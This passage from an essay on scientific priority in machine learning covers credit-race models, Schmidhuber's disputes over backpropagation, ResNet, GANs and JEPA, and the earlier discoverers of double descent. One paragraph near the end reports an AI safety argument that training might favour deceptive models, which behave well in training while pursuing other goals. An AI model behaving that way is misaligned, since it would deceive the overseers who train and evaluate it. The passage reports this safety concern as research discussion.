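In the simulation, credit varies, but everyone eventually hears about the discovery, whoever wins. In a network of 100 people, this always takes 98 steps. The model therefore doesn't imply that an idea will spread further if a famous lab finds it. In reality, a paper that no well-connected person mentions may have hardly any readers, so the model leaves out one of the main ways an author's position could affect an idea's success.

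### Renaming, late rediscovery and unequal resources

The models also assume that everybody can tell when two discoveries are the same. If the second team gives the idea a new name, it may get full credit too, as Mary Tai did for the trapezoidal rule. The priority rule then does not discourage duplicated work, and may even reward it.

Late rediscoveries don't fit Strevens's argument well either, because it depends on later successes adding little. That is reasonable if two teams finish a few weeks apart and everyone reads the first paper. But if the first paper has gone unread for thirty years, the rediscovery may provide nearly all of the benefit, and a strict priority rule would still give its author nothing. Researchers would then have little reason to revive old ideas, unless they could avoid mentioning where the ideas came from. Rubin and Schneider's historical examples include gaps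 of decades, but their simulation covers only simultaneous discoveries.

Kitcher's chemists are interchangeable, and Rubin and Schneider's scientists differ only in their group and connections. Machine learning labs differ enormously in computing power, money and staff. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model a race between scientists with unequal resources who may also decline to enter. (Other models deal with how competition makes scientists rush their papers.)

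In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol have 10, 5 and 4 units of "scientific capital" and are deciding whether to try to decode a prehistoric inscription. The solution is worth 20 to whoever finds it first. Entering has a fixed cost of 4 per person, and the entrants together give up usual work with an expected value of 5. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the entrants' total capital, so each expects a net gain of 15 times that share, minus 4.

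If Alice and Bob enter, Bob expects 15 × 5/15 − 4 = 1. Carol would expect 15 × 4/19 − 4, or about −0.8, if she joined them, so she stays out. In a second equilibrium, Carol enters and Bob doesn't, but Bergstrom and colleagues think this is less plausible because Bob would lose less than Carol by entering a race with two people already in it.

Under this model, small machine learning groups should avoid famous problems that large labs are already working on. That might help neglected ideas if the small groups work on those instead. But the field could also lose an approach that only Carol would have tried. The model leaves out this loss because its scientists differ in how fast they work but not in what they try.

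Bergstrom and colleagues also found that letting scientists publish partial results can slow the solution of a problem. Some may leave after getting credit for the easy stages, even though they would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution earned credit. Nobody starts on a problem unless the prestige on offer outweighs what they would lose by neglecting their usual work. An AI safety problem that offers little prestige would therefore attract few people, however much society would gain from a solution.

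## Case history: disputes over who invented deep learning methods

Most of the famous credit disputes in machine learning concern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Each layer uses adjustable numbers called weights to transform the numbers it gets from the previous layer. Training changes the weights to make the output more accurate.

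Jürgen Schmidhuber, the scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, has complained about the credit for at least four of these methods. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, Schmidhuber (2013) admitted to being "obsessed with proper credit assignment". Some of the older work he wants credited is his own, and some is by people with no connection to IDSIA. We can't tell from one person's complaints how credit disputes usually go, but the papers on both sides contain equations, so we can check how much they share.

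### Backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to a network's error. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w_1$ to get $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a second weight $w_2$ to get its output $y$. If $x = 2$, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, then $h = 6$ and $y = 3$. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the error is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2 = 2$. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards with the chain rule of calculus:

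$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y} = 2, \quad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = 2h = 12, \quad \frac{\partial E}{\partial h} = 2w_2 = 1, \quad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = 1 \cdot x = 2$$

The calculation for each layer reuses results from the layer above, so one backward pass is enough even for a network with billions of weights. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

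Researchers in control theory had derived the basics of backpropagation by the early 1960s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, published the efficient, general form of the method. His thesis, which wasn't about neural networks, presented it as a way to trace how rounding errors build up in a long computation. Paul Werbos described a version in a 1974 dissertation and later applied it to neural networks, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. They trained a network on facts about two family trees and found that units in its hidden layers had come to represent features that nobody had programmed in, such as a person's generation.

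All of these methods use the same backward calculation. The 1986 paper added evidence that this calculation could make a network learn useful internal representations.

Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize partly for work on backpropagation. Schmidhuber replied with a 6,300-word critique accusing Honda of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* quotes Hinton's 2020 response on Reddit. Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart had found it independently after people in other fields. He admitted that "there were previous inventors that we failed to cite" because he and his coauthors had not known the history. He claimed credit only for showing clearly that the method could learn interesting representations, which he said made it popular.

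Linnainmaa's work on backpropagation was easy to miss. *Discovering Predictable Classifications* (Schmidhuber and Prelinger, 1992) cited Werbos, LeCun, Parker and Rumelhart for the method, but not Linnainmaa, whom Schmidhuber now names as its inventor. The paper also described its networks as "standard back-prop networks", so the method had become routine long before the dispute over the Honda Prize.

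### Residual networks

Before 2015, adding layers to an already deep network often made it worse, even on its training data. Two designs solved this problem that year by letting each layer's input skip past the layer.

In May, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed layers of the form

$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + (1 - T(x))\,x$$

Here $H(x)$ is what an ordinary layer would compute, and $T(x)$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set for each input. When the gate is near 0, the layer copies its input almost unchanged. Later that year, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber reported in *Training Very Deep Networks* that simple gradient descent could train such networks even with hundreds of layers.

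In December, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft posted the residual network, or ResNet, which had just won the main ImageNet image recognition competition with up to 152 layers. Its layers have no gate:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Schmidhuber describes ResNet as a Highway network with its gates open. This is accurate for the general layer that the original Highway paper starts from, which has one gate multiplying $H(x)$ and another multiplying $x$. Fixing both gates at 1 gives ResNet. But the version that Srivastava and colleagues tested uses gates $T$ and $1 - T$, which always add up to 1, so no setting gives $H(x) + x$. The closest is $T = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives half that sum. Halving the copied input at each of fifty layers would leave less than a quadrillionth of it at the end.

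One can also rearrange the tied version:

$$y = x + T(x)\,(H(x) - x)$$

The Highway layer that people used is a residual layer with a particular choice of $F$, which makes it a special case of ResNet. But ResNet is also a special case of the general Highway layer. So showing that one method is a special case of another doesn't settle which of them contains the invention.

In a plain layer with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, $H$ and the gate each have 2,550 adjustable numbers, so dropping the gate halves the total. In a 2016 follow-up, He and colleagues put gates into a 110-layer ResNet and tested it on a standard set of small images. Its error rate was 6.6% without gates, 8.7% with the best setting of Highway-style gates and about 12% when both terms were halved. These were the ResNet team's own experiments on a network designed to work without gates. Members of the Highway team instead stressed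 the similarity between the designs in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), describing the layers of both as gradually refining one estimate.

Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, set out a timeline of the idea and pointed out that the ResNet paper had become the most cited scientific article of the century. The timeline goes back to Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, supervised by Schmidhuber, and to the long short-term memory (LSTM), which the two of them published in 1997. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and adds new information to a stored value:

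$$c_t = c_{t-1} + \text{gated new information}$$

This has the same additive form as ResNet, but across time steps that share weights rather than across separate layers. The order of the dates is right, and Highway networks did come seven months before ResNet. The starting point is more debatable. According to the Wikipedia article *Residual neural network*, a 1988 network already added a "short-cut connection" to a layer's output, although that shortcut had its own weights and did not simply copy the input. The timeline should start in 1988 if all shortcuts count, but it can start in 1991 if only exact copies do.

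Kaiming He and colleagues cited Highway networks but called them concurrent work, although the Highway networks paper had appeared seven months earlier. Conferences now allow a gap of only two or three months for concurrent work.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposed goals. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into, say, an image. The discriminator $D$ looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is a real one from the training data. Training pulls them in opposite directions on one objective:

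$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow says he had the idea about two weeks before that year's deadline for NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS. If a GAN's training succeeds completely, the generated images are so good that the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real, can only output ½ for every image.

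Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, argued that two older methods had already used this kind of contest. The first is the artificial curiosity of 1990, in which a controller $C$ chooses an action $a$ and a second network $M$ predicts the world's reaction $r(a)$. Using squared error, the objective is

$$\max_C \min_M \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(a) - r(a) \rVert^2$$

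The controller earns reward wherever the predictor is still wrong, so it keeps looking for situations that the predictor hasn't mastered.

Schmidhuber derives a GAN from the 1990 system by fixing several details. The controller acts only once, without observing its environment, and its action is to produce an image. The environment returns 1 if that image is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. In a fixed share of trials, a real image replaces the controller's own. The derivation works, but the 1990 report contains none of these choices. Together they turn a method for exploring an unfamiliar environment into one for producing convincing images, so one could reasonably say that making them was the invention.

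The other method is predictability minimization, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991. An encoder turns a piece of data $x$ into a code made of several numbers $y_i$. For each number, a predictor $P_i$ tries to guess it from all the others, while training pushes the encoder to make those guesses fail:

$$\max_{\text{encoder}} \min_P \; \mathbb{E} \sum_i \left(P_i(y_{-i}) - y_i\right)^2$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the code without its $i$-th number. Suppose the code has two numbers, each 0 or 1 equally often. If they are always equal, the predictors are always right and the error is zero. If they are independent, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 for each. The encoder therefore learns to make its numbers independent of one another. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, suggested using such codes to speed up other learning and to detect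 novelty.

A GAN works in the opposite direction, starting from random codes and producing data. Predictability minimization could also have generated new data with an added decoder, but Schmidhuber acknowledges that no paper on the method explicitly mentioned this use.

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues listed three differences between predictability minimization and their generative adversarial networks (GANs). Schmidhuber disputes two of them in his paper. They wrote that the older method was not a minimax game, in which one side maximizes what the other minimizes, and that its contest was only an addition to some other training task. Schmidhuber quotes a 1996 paper that describes a minimax contest and trains on nothing else. He is right on the first point. The second is less clear-cut, because he and Prelinger used predictability minimization in 1992 as one term in a larger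 objective. The remaining difference is that a GAN's generator produces a whole image for the other network to judge, whereas the older method compares single numbers with predictions of them.

The disagreement became public in December 2016, when Goodfellow gave the tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* at NIPS in Barcelona. Schmidhuber stood up in the audience and asked how GANs related to predictability minimization. Goodfellow replied that they had already discussed this by email, and preferred to continue the tutorial. Schmidhuber later made the case in a 2019 paper, which the journal *Neural Networks* published in 2020.

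### World models and JEPA

A world model predicts what will happen next, usually so that a robot or program can compare possible actions before acting. LeCun has argued since 2022 that such models shouldn't try to predict every detail. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of a keynote from September 2026, gives the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, which the current frame doesn't reveal.

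LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns what the system has seen, $x$, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second encoder does the same for the target, $y$, and a predictor tries to get from the first embedding to the second. A simple form of the loss is

$$\lVert P(E_1(x)) - E_2(y) \rVert^2$$

The encoders could make this zero by always outputting the same numbers, which would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and every JEPA needs a way to prevent it.

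In a note from March 2026, *Who invented JEPA?*, Schmidhuber called the design "essentially identical" to the predictability maximization (PMAX) that Schmidhuber and Prelinger had published in 1992. The first example in their report is a sentence that begins "Henrietta eats ...". From these two words one can predict that the next word will be some kind of food, but not which food. Schmidhuber and Prelinger therefore trained one network, $T_2$, to classify the next word and another, $T_1$, to predict the classification instead of the word. They added up the squared mismatches over all training examples $p$:

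$$M = \sum_p \lVert y^{p,1} - y^{p,2} \rVert^2$$

where $y^{p,1}$ is the prediction and $y^{p,2}$ the classification. $T_1$ minimizes $M$. $T_2$ minimizes a weighted sum of $M$ and a second term, which penalizes it for giving different inputs the same classification. This is the core of JEPA, including the protection against collapse, and it rests on the same argument that LeCun makes with the camera.

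Unlike PMAX, JEPA has a separate predictor, which can also take an action as an input. This makes JEPA usable for planning. Schmidhuber and Prelinger considered adding separate predictors and rejected them as "unnecessary additional complexity". In a post reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*, Schmidhuber illustrates the similarity with the simplest version of PMAX, which uses an autoencoder. But an autoencoder has to reconstruct its raw input, and avoiding such reconstruction is one of the main reasons for using JEPA. The versions of PMAX without an autoencoder are closer to JEPA.

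The 1992 experiments were tiny. In one, each network received two strips of four black or white pixels, one a copy of the other shifted left or right, and had to discover the direction of the shift. The networks succeeded in all ten runs. Each had 12 hidden units and therefore about 120 adjustable numbers, compared with about 15 million in LeWorldModel, a small JEPA from 2026. The same post now claims that PMAX "outperformed" IMAX, an earlier method by Suzanna Becker and Hinton, on this task. The 1992 report describes the performance as "comparable", with simpler training, and openly relates its approach to IMAX. Hinton, whom Schmidhuber accuses of not crediting others, therefore also helped develop a precursor of JEPA.

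In *The Eighty-Year Argument*, DeSegur recounts LeCun's side of a dispute with Schmidhuber over world models. LeCun gave a lecture, *World Models* (2026), at Brown University on 1 April, and Schmidhuber then complained about missing credit. LeCun replied on LinkedIn, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." He traced world models to control theorists of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and cited a neural network by Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow that learned to back up a simulated truck.

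LeCun is right that neural world models came before Schmidhuber's February 1990 technical report on them. DeSegur lists a journal article by Nguyen and Widrow from April 1990, which would make Schmidhuber first, but Schmidhuber's own 2019 paper on GANs cites a 1989 conference version and names it among the work that the 1990 report generalized. Schmidhuber also makes a narrower claim, that he was the first to use the term "world model" for a neural network that makes predictions, and Nguyen and Widrow's paper doesn't refute that.

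LeCun's answer about world models does not address the complaint about PMAX. He responded to that complaint with a joke, which the Lifeboat Foundation page also reproduces. In the joke, he says that he wrote down $f(x) = 0$ as a high school student and must therefore have invented everything, since every theory is a special case of this equation with suitable definitions of $f$ and $x$.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

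John Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Nobel committee's explanation centred on two networks that borrow ideas from physics. Hopfield's, from 1982, stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Its units behave like tiny magnets that point up ($s_i = 1$) or down ($s_i = -1$), and each arrangement has an energy:

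$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} s_i s_j$$

A positive weight $w_{ij}$ lowers the energy when two units agree. The network flips one unit at a time whenever this reduces the energy, until it reaches a low point that corresponds to a stored pattern. The committee credited Hinton with building on this network to create the Boltzmann machine, which assigns higher probability to lower-energy arrangements and can learn the characteristic features of a set of examples.

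Schmidhuber objected that in 1972 Shun-ichi Amari had published a network of the same kind, which also learned to store patterns. Schmidhuber also argued that deep learning began in Ukraine in 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a working method for training networks with many layers.

Amari has a stronger case than Ivakhnenko, because Amari's earlier network resembles Hopfield's in both structure and purpose. Hopfield's main addition was the energy function, which let physicists apply their existing theory of magnetic materials. That was a good reason for a physics committee to honour Hopfield, but not to leave out Amari, since three people can share a Nobel Prize and the committee chose only two. Ivakhnenko died in 2007, which made him ineligible. The 1965 method also had little to do with energy or magnets, although the award's broad wording makes its absence more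 noticeable.

### Is the idea or the demonstration the contribution?

After LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton reviewed deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, Schmidhuber stated a general rule that inventors should get credit for inventing a method and popularizers for popularizing it. Anyone who reinvents a method and later learns of the earlier version "must at least make it clear later", he wrote. No conference has adopted this honour code. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* applied the rule to the review in detail. One complaint was that the review did not cite Rina Dechter, who had introduced the term "deep learning" to the field in 1986.

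One argument for crediting whoever published an idea first is that early inventors often can't demonstrate their ideas. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about a million times more expensive in 1991 than in 2019. If credit goes mainly to whoever makes an idea work at scale, it will tend to go to people who have large computers at the right time, and researchers will have less reason to publish ideas that current hardware can't run.

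LeCun takes the opposite view, that "ideas are a dime a dozen" and what matters is showing how to make them work. A field has far more plausible ideas than it can test, and a working system helps people see which ones deserve their time. Ideas are also hard to define. As LeCun's joke about $f(x) = 0$ illustrates, a sufficiently general proposal will cover almost anything that comes later, whether or not it helped anyone get there. In 1992 PMAX was one of many promising schemes, and the results on four-pixel strips did not show that it was the one to pursue.

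akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, takes a position between the two. The essay responds to a June 2026 piece by Schmidhuber and David Ha, a researcher at the company Sakana AI, about Schmidhuber's work in 1991. It accepts the early dates but insists on credit for the people who spent decades making the ideas work at scale.

The two views conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests. A paper can cite PMAX and still claim credit for a working system, so valuing demonstrations is no reason to omit the citation. The views do conflict over prizes, which can honour only a few people, and over names such as "Hopfield network". Even there, "making it work" is a matter of degree. Highway networks trained successfully with hundreds of layers before Kaiming He and colleagues won a well-known competition with a simpler design and received nearly all of the fame.

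### Did the disputes change what people built?

The disputes over who invented backpropagation came too late to affect its adoption. Researchers were already using it widely by the early 1990s, and the fact that Hinton did not invent it gave them no reason to stop in 2020.

Ignorance of the older Highway networks can't explain why residual networks (ResNet) became more popular. The ResNet paper discussed Highway networks, and Liao (2016), in *Highway Networks and Residual Networks*, taught both designs to students at the University of Toronto on 26 January 2016, less than seven weeks after ResNet appeared. People who knew about both still mostly chose ResNet, which was simpler and had more impressive results.

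Later accounts of ResNet's origins differ. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, presents ResNet as a highway network with simplified connections. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) mentions highway networks but credits Kaiming He and colleagues with introducing the residual connection. Schmidhuber's campaign may have influenced some of these accounts, but a reader of either one would build the same network.

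JEPA offers the best test, because Schmidhuber objected in July 2022, within weeks of LeCun's proposal and before the main systems existed. LeCun replied publicly at the time, declining to get into "a sterile dispute". According to DeSegur, none of the four main JEPA papers that followed, from I-JEPA in 2023 to LeWorldModel in March 2026, cites PMAX. The papers used several methods to prevent collapse. I-JEPA makes the target encoder a slow-moving average of the other encoder, and LeJEPA, from 2025, pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution. Neither used predictability minimization, the method Schmidhuber and Prelinger preferred for this purpose. In September 2026, six months after Schmidhuber's note, *MA-JEPA* (2026) still credited the architecture to LeCun and to the I-JEPA paper. The complaint had no visible effect on any of this work, although this is too few papers to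 rule out an effect elsewhere.

Schmidhuber did get an audience at two workshops on world models in 2026. Randall Balestriero, who co-wrote LeJEPA with LeCun, held the first with colleagues in Montreal in February. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (aadimnepal, 2026) records about 158 people attending in person and a talk by Schmidhuber on the history of the subject. He gave a keynote at the second on 27 April, a few weeks after the exchange with LeCun (ICLR, *Invited Talk # 1*, 2026). The Montreal talk came before the March note, and organizers usually invite keynote speakers well in advance, so the spring quarrel probably didn't cause either invitation. Schmidhuber also reports that Michal Valko, who led the team behind a related 2020 method called BYOL, has praised PMAX and listed its similarities to later work.

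Priority disputes don't appear to have affected prizes either. Four years after Schmidhuber criticized Hinton's Honda Prize, Hinton received a Nobel Prize, although for different work.

Schmidhuber's ideas on world models did find new users, but through a modern demonstration of his 1990 proposal. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber published *World Models*, in which they trained a small controller entirely inside a neural network's simulation of a game. Ha has said that Schmidhuber's contributions "have deeply shaped my own thinking over the years". This supports LeCun's view of how ideas spread, whoever deserves the credit for them.

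Older papers can also contain warnings that save later researchers trouble. The curiosity method of 1990 rewards an agent for prediction errors, so an agent in front of a television showing random noise might watch it forever. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions instead. Researchers who revived curiosity in the 2010s had to deal with the same problem, so a priority dispute that led them to the 1991 paper would have been useful. GAN researchers had less to gain, since Schmidhuber concedes that it isn't obvious that the later improvements to curiosity would help GANs.

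Citation counts would be a better test than these anecdotes, but nobody seems to have published counts for Linnainmaa's thesis, the Highway papers or PMAX from before and after the complaints. A rise wouldn't prove much, because the number of machine learning papers has grown so quickly that most old work gets cited more. One would have to compare each paper with others of similar age and subject that nobody had campaigned for. Even then, extra citations to Linnainmaa would show only that authors had changed whom they credit for a method they already used. It would be stronger evidence if somebody tested whether a part of PMAX that JEPA lacks, such as predictability minimization, prevents collapse in a modern network.

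## Case history: double descent and its earlier discoverers

Double descent became one of the best-known findings in machine learning theory in 2019, but most of the credit went to researchers who were not the first to observe it. In 2020 another group described the earlier work in a short letter to the journal. The credited researchers published a reply and cited the older papers afterwards, and no lasting dispute followed.

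*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reported that a model's test error (its error on new examples) fell, rose and then fell again as the model gained parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Textbooks warn that a model with too many parameters will overfit, meaning that it fits accidents in its training examples and does worse on new ones, so the error should only fall and then rise, in a U shape. In the paper, the error peaked where the number of parameters $p$ equalled the number of training examples $n$, which is where the model could first fit every training example exactly. The error then fell again, often below the bottom of the U.

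In a 2019 paper, Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues trained simple models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model with 10,000 parameters did no better than guessing, while much larger models beat the best small one. They found the same rise and fall in error in random forests and small neural networks, although the error of a network with ten outputs peaked at about ten parameters per example.

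### Why the error peaks

Linear regression shows the mechanism of double descent. Suppose each outcome is a weighted sum of $p$ features plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the $n$ training examples. When $p$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit these examples perfectly, and the minimum-norm rule selects the set with the smallest sum of squares.

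Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the expected test error exactly. If the model includes every relevant feature, fitting the noise adds

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ for } p \le n-2, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ for } p \ge n+2$$

and the expected error is infinite in between. Leo Breiman and David Freedman had worked out the case of $p \le n$ in 1983. For 100 training examples, the formulas give:

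| Parameters $p$ | Error from fitting noise | Error from missed signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 10 σ² | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 σ² | 0.09 ‖β‖² |
| 200 | 1.0 σ² | 0.50 ‖β‖² |

A single training example shows why extra parameters can help. With one feature $x$, the coefficient is off by the noise divided by $x$, which is enormous if $x$ is near zero. With twelve features, the minimum-norm fit spreads the same noise over twelve coefficients. Their total squared error from noise is the squared noise divided by the sum of the twelve squared features. That sum is rarely near zero, so the error averages only σ²/10, where σ² is the noise variance. With 100 examples and about 100 features, some combination of features will barely vary in the training data, so the noise has a huge effect on its coefficient. Adding more features makes this less likely.

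The last column of the table is a bias term, $\lVert\beta\rVert^2(1 - n/p)$, where $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared true coefficients. It remains when $p$ exceeds $n$ because 100 examples cannot determine 200 coefficients. Since it grows with $p$, a bigger model has lower error only if its extra features add enough signal to offset the increase in bias.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu illustrate this with 40 examples and 100 relevant features, setting $\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.04$. If the model includes features in random order, their formula gives a total error of 1.04 with no features, 25.7 with 38, 3.0 with 50 and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model is best here. But if someone already knew which features mattered most and added those first, the best model would have no more features than examples.

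### Physicists and pattern recognition researchers

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) begins the history in 1989, when F. Vallet and two colleagues trained minimum-norm classifiers on artificial data. As they increased the number of examples, the classifiers' error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The mechanism is much the same when the number of features varies instead. Swapping $n$ and $p$ turns each of the noise formulas above into the other, so with 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the noise term from 1.0σ² to 10σ². However, Vallet's curves don't directly show that a bigger model can be better.

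In 1990 the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for very large models in particular settings, that the error falls on both sides of the peak. Researchers in pattern recognition also studied the effect, which they called "peaking", and Šarūnas Raudys and Robert Duin analysed it for a linear classifier in 1998. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data with the number of features on the horizontal axis, and Loog and colleagues invite readers to compare these with the 2018 paper's. Duin's curves are the closest match, although Vallet's came eleven years earlier.

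The earliest date for double descent is a little uncertain. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it "at least" to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues, and also lists a 1991 paper by LeCun and colleagues. Wilson says that assigning priority is not the aim.

Belkin and colleagues had suggested reasons why people might have overlooked double descent in a passage of the 2018 paper headed "Historical absence". Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used richer models almost always added regularization, which discourages complicated fits and can hide the peak. People training neural networks tended to stop as soon as the test error stopped improving, which has a similar effect. These reasons plausibly explain why few people saw the peak, but some had seen it. The paper cited four earlier observations of the transition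 in neural networks, including one in a 1997 paper that Opper co-wrote, but did not mention Opper's 1990 proof.

### One letter and one reply

Loog and colleagues sent their letter to *PNAS*, the journal that had published the paper. They wrote that double descent "has not been overlooked historically", but that the new findings went "significantly" beyond the older ones on linear models. The letter cited 2016 work on peaking by two of them, so they stood to gain some of the credit it asked for, though most would go to other people.

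In May 2020 the journal printed a response, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon*. That October, Belkin, Hsu and Xu revised their paper on linear models. In the revision they acknowledge that the shape of the curve appears "throughout in the literature", and cite Vallet, Opper and the letter, which is roughly what Schmidhuber's proposed honour code would require. They also describe the letter as focusing on "the curious peak in the curve", which suggests that they considered the peak less important than the descent after it.

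Both sides could be right, since one group was defending an observation and the other a broader claim about modern models. *PNAS*'s practice of publishing letters and replies probably also helped, since machine learning conferences offer few ways to correct a missing citation.

The correction reached some later authors. *What causes the test error?* (2020) cites both the letter and the reply, and *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) mentions Vallet's early work. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that physicists had already identified the "essential structure" of the phenomenon. But five years after the letter, *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) still credits Belkin and colleagues with first observing it in linear regression. These few papers can't show how often authors now cite the older work.

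### Why the 2019 version spread

The name "double descent" probably helped, because it describes the whole curve, while "peaking" describes only the part that people wanted to avoid. The older term was also ambiguous. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns against confusing peaking as the number of examples grows with peaking as the number of features grows, and says that the latter attracted new attention as double descent. The new term in effect renamed a known phenomenon, which also happens in interpretability.

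Belkin and colleagues also connected the curve to a puzzle many people were trying to solve. By 2018, practitioners routinely trained neural networks that fitted their training data perfectly and still predicted well, which seemed to contradict the textbooks. In 1990, few people had a reason to train a model with far more parameters than examples. The older result was in the same position as Jordan's theorem in algebra, which nobody pursued until there was a use for it.

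The puzzle and its timing can't be the whole explanation, because two other groups posted papers on the same transition in neural networks in October 2018, two months before Belkin and colleagues posted theirs. One paper compared the transition to "jamming", in which loose particles lock together when packed tightly. Neither paper used the name "double descent", but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because Belkin and colleagues also covered more kinds of model and proposed one curve for all of them.

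So many people were close to the idea that it would probably have reached the field soon even without the 2018 paper. In early 2019 four teams, one of them Belkin, Hsu and Xu, posted mathematical analyses of minimum-norm regression. Some were presumably responding to the 2018 paper, but the October papers could have prompted similar work without it.

In December 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues published *Deep Double Descent*, with a summary on the blog of OpenAI, a well-known lab. They found the effect in modern image and translation models, and showed that error could also rise and fall again during training. That same month Evan Hubinger explained their paper and the earlier one by Belkin and colleagues to AI safety researchers in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a post on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that Belkin and colleagues "first discovered" the phenomenon. Loog and colleagues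 had not yet published their letter. Nearly forty later posts and comments link to Hubinger's post, and one reader said it had noticeably changed their forecast of when advanced AI would arrive.

Hubinger took double descent as strong evidence that training favours simple and fast solutions. This mattered for safety because such a preference might also favour deceptive models, which behave well in training while pursuing other goals. The older papers would have been a useful check on this argument because they show the same curve in linear models, where a preference for small coefficients is enough to produce it and speed is irrelevant. But a careful reader could have learned much the same from Belkin and colleagues, who had demonstrated the curve in models far simpler than deep networks, so knowing who came first would have added little.

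### Had anyone missed something useful?

The older literature contained practical advice. According to Loog and colleagues, Vallet's group had shown that regularization helps. Marina Skurichina and Duin found in 1998 that adding pure noise features could improve a classifier at the peak, because it moved the classifier past the point where $p$ equals $n$. Other results suggested that some methods, such as linear support vector machines, might have no peak.

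In 2019 Trevor Hastie and colleagues went further, showing that the right amount of regularization removes the double descent shape from linear regression entirely. The finding about support vector machines needed qualifying, since *The Shape of Learning Curves* reports a peak with a closely related training objective. Researchers in 2018 could therefore have learned from the older papers where to look, but they would still have had to do most of the work.

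*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the plots for trees, boosting and linear regression combine two different ways of adding parameters on one axis. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first let a single decision tree grow as many leaves as it could use, then averaged more and more trees. Adding leaves gives an error curve that is U-shaped or levels off, while adding trees only lowers the error. The peak appears where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

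Linear regression has a similar switch at $p = n$. Beyond that point, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to an ordinary fit with $n$ coefficients, one for each of $n$ directions in the data. With 100 examples, going from 110 features to 200 still leaves 100 coefficients to fit, but it gives the model better directions. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against the number of parameters that a model effectively uses on new data, the curves returned to the traditional U shape. They note that Raudys and Duin in 1998, and a 2016 paper on peaking, had already pointed out related links between minimum-norm solutions and reducing the number of dimensions. People interested in double descent could have used this neglected theory much sooner.

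Before this reinterpretation, *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) had already turned the linear regression curve into two U shapes by measuring complexity differently. Neither paper settles what happens in deep networks, and work on the simpler models continues. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) studies a model that Belkin, Hsu and Xu had analysed, and *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) cites both the modern literature and the papers by Vallet, Opper, and Raudys and Duin.

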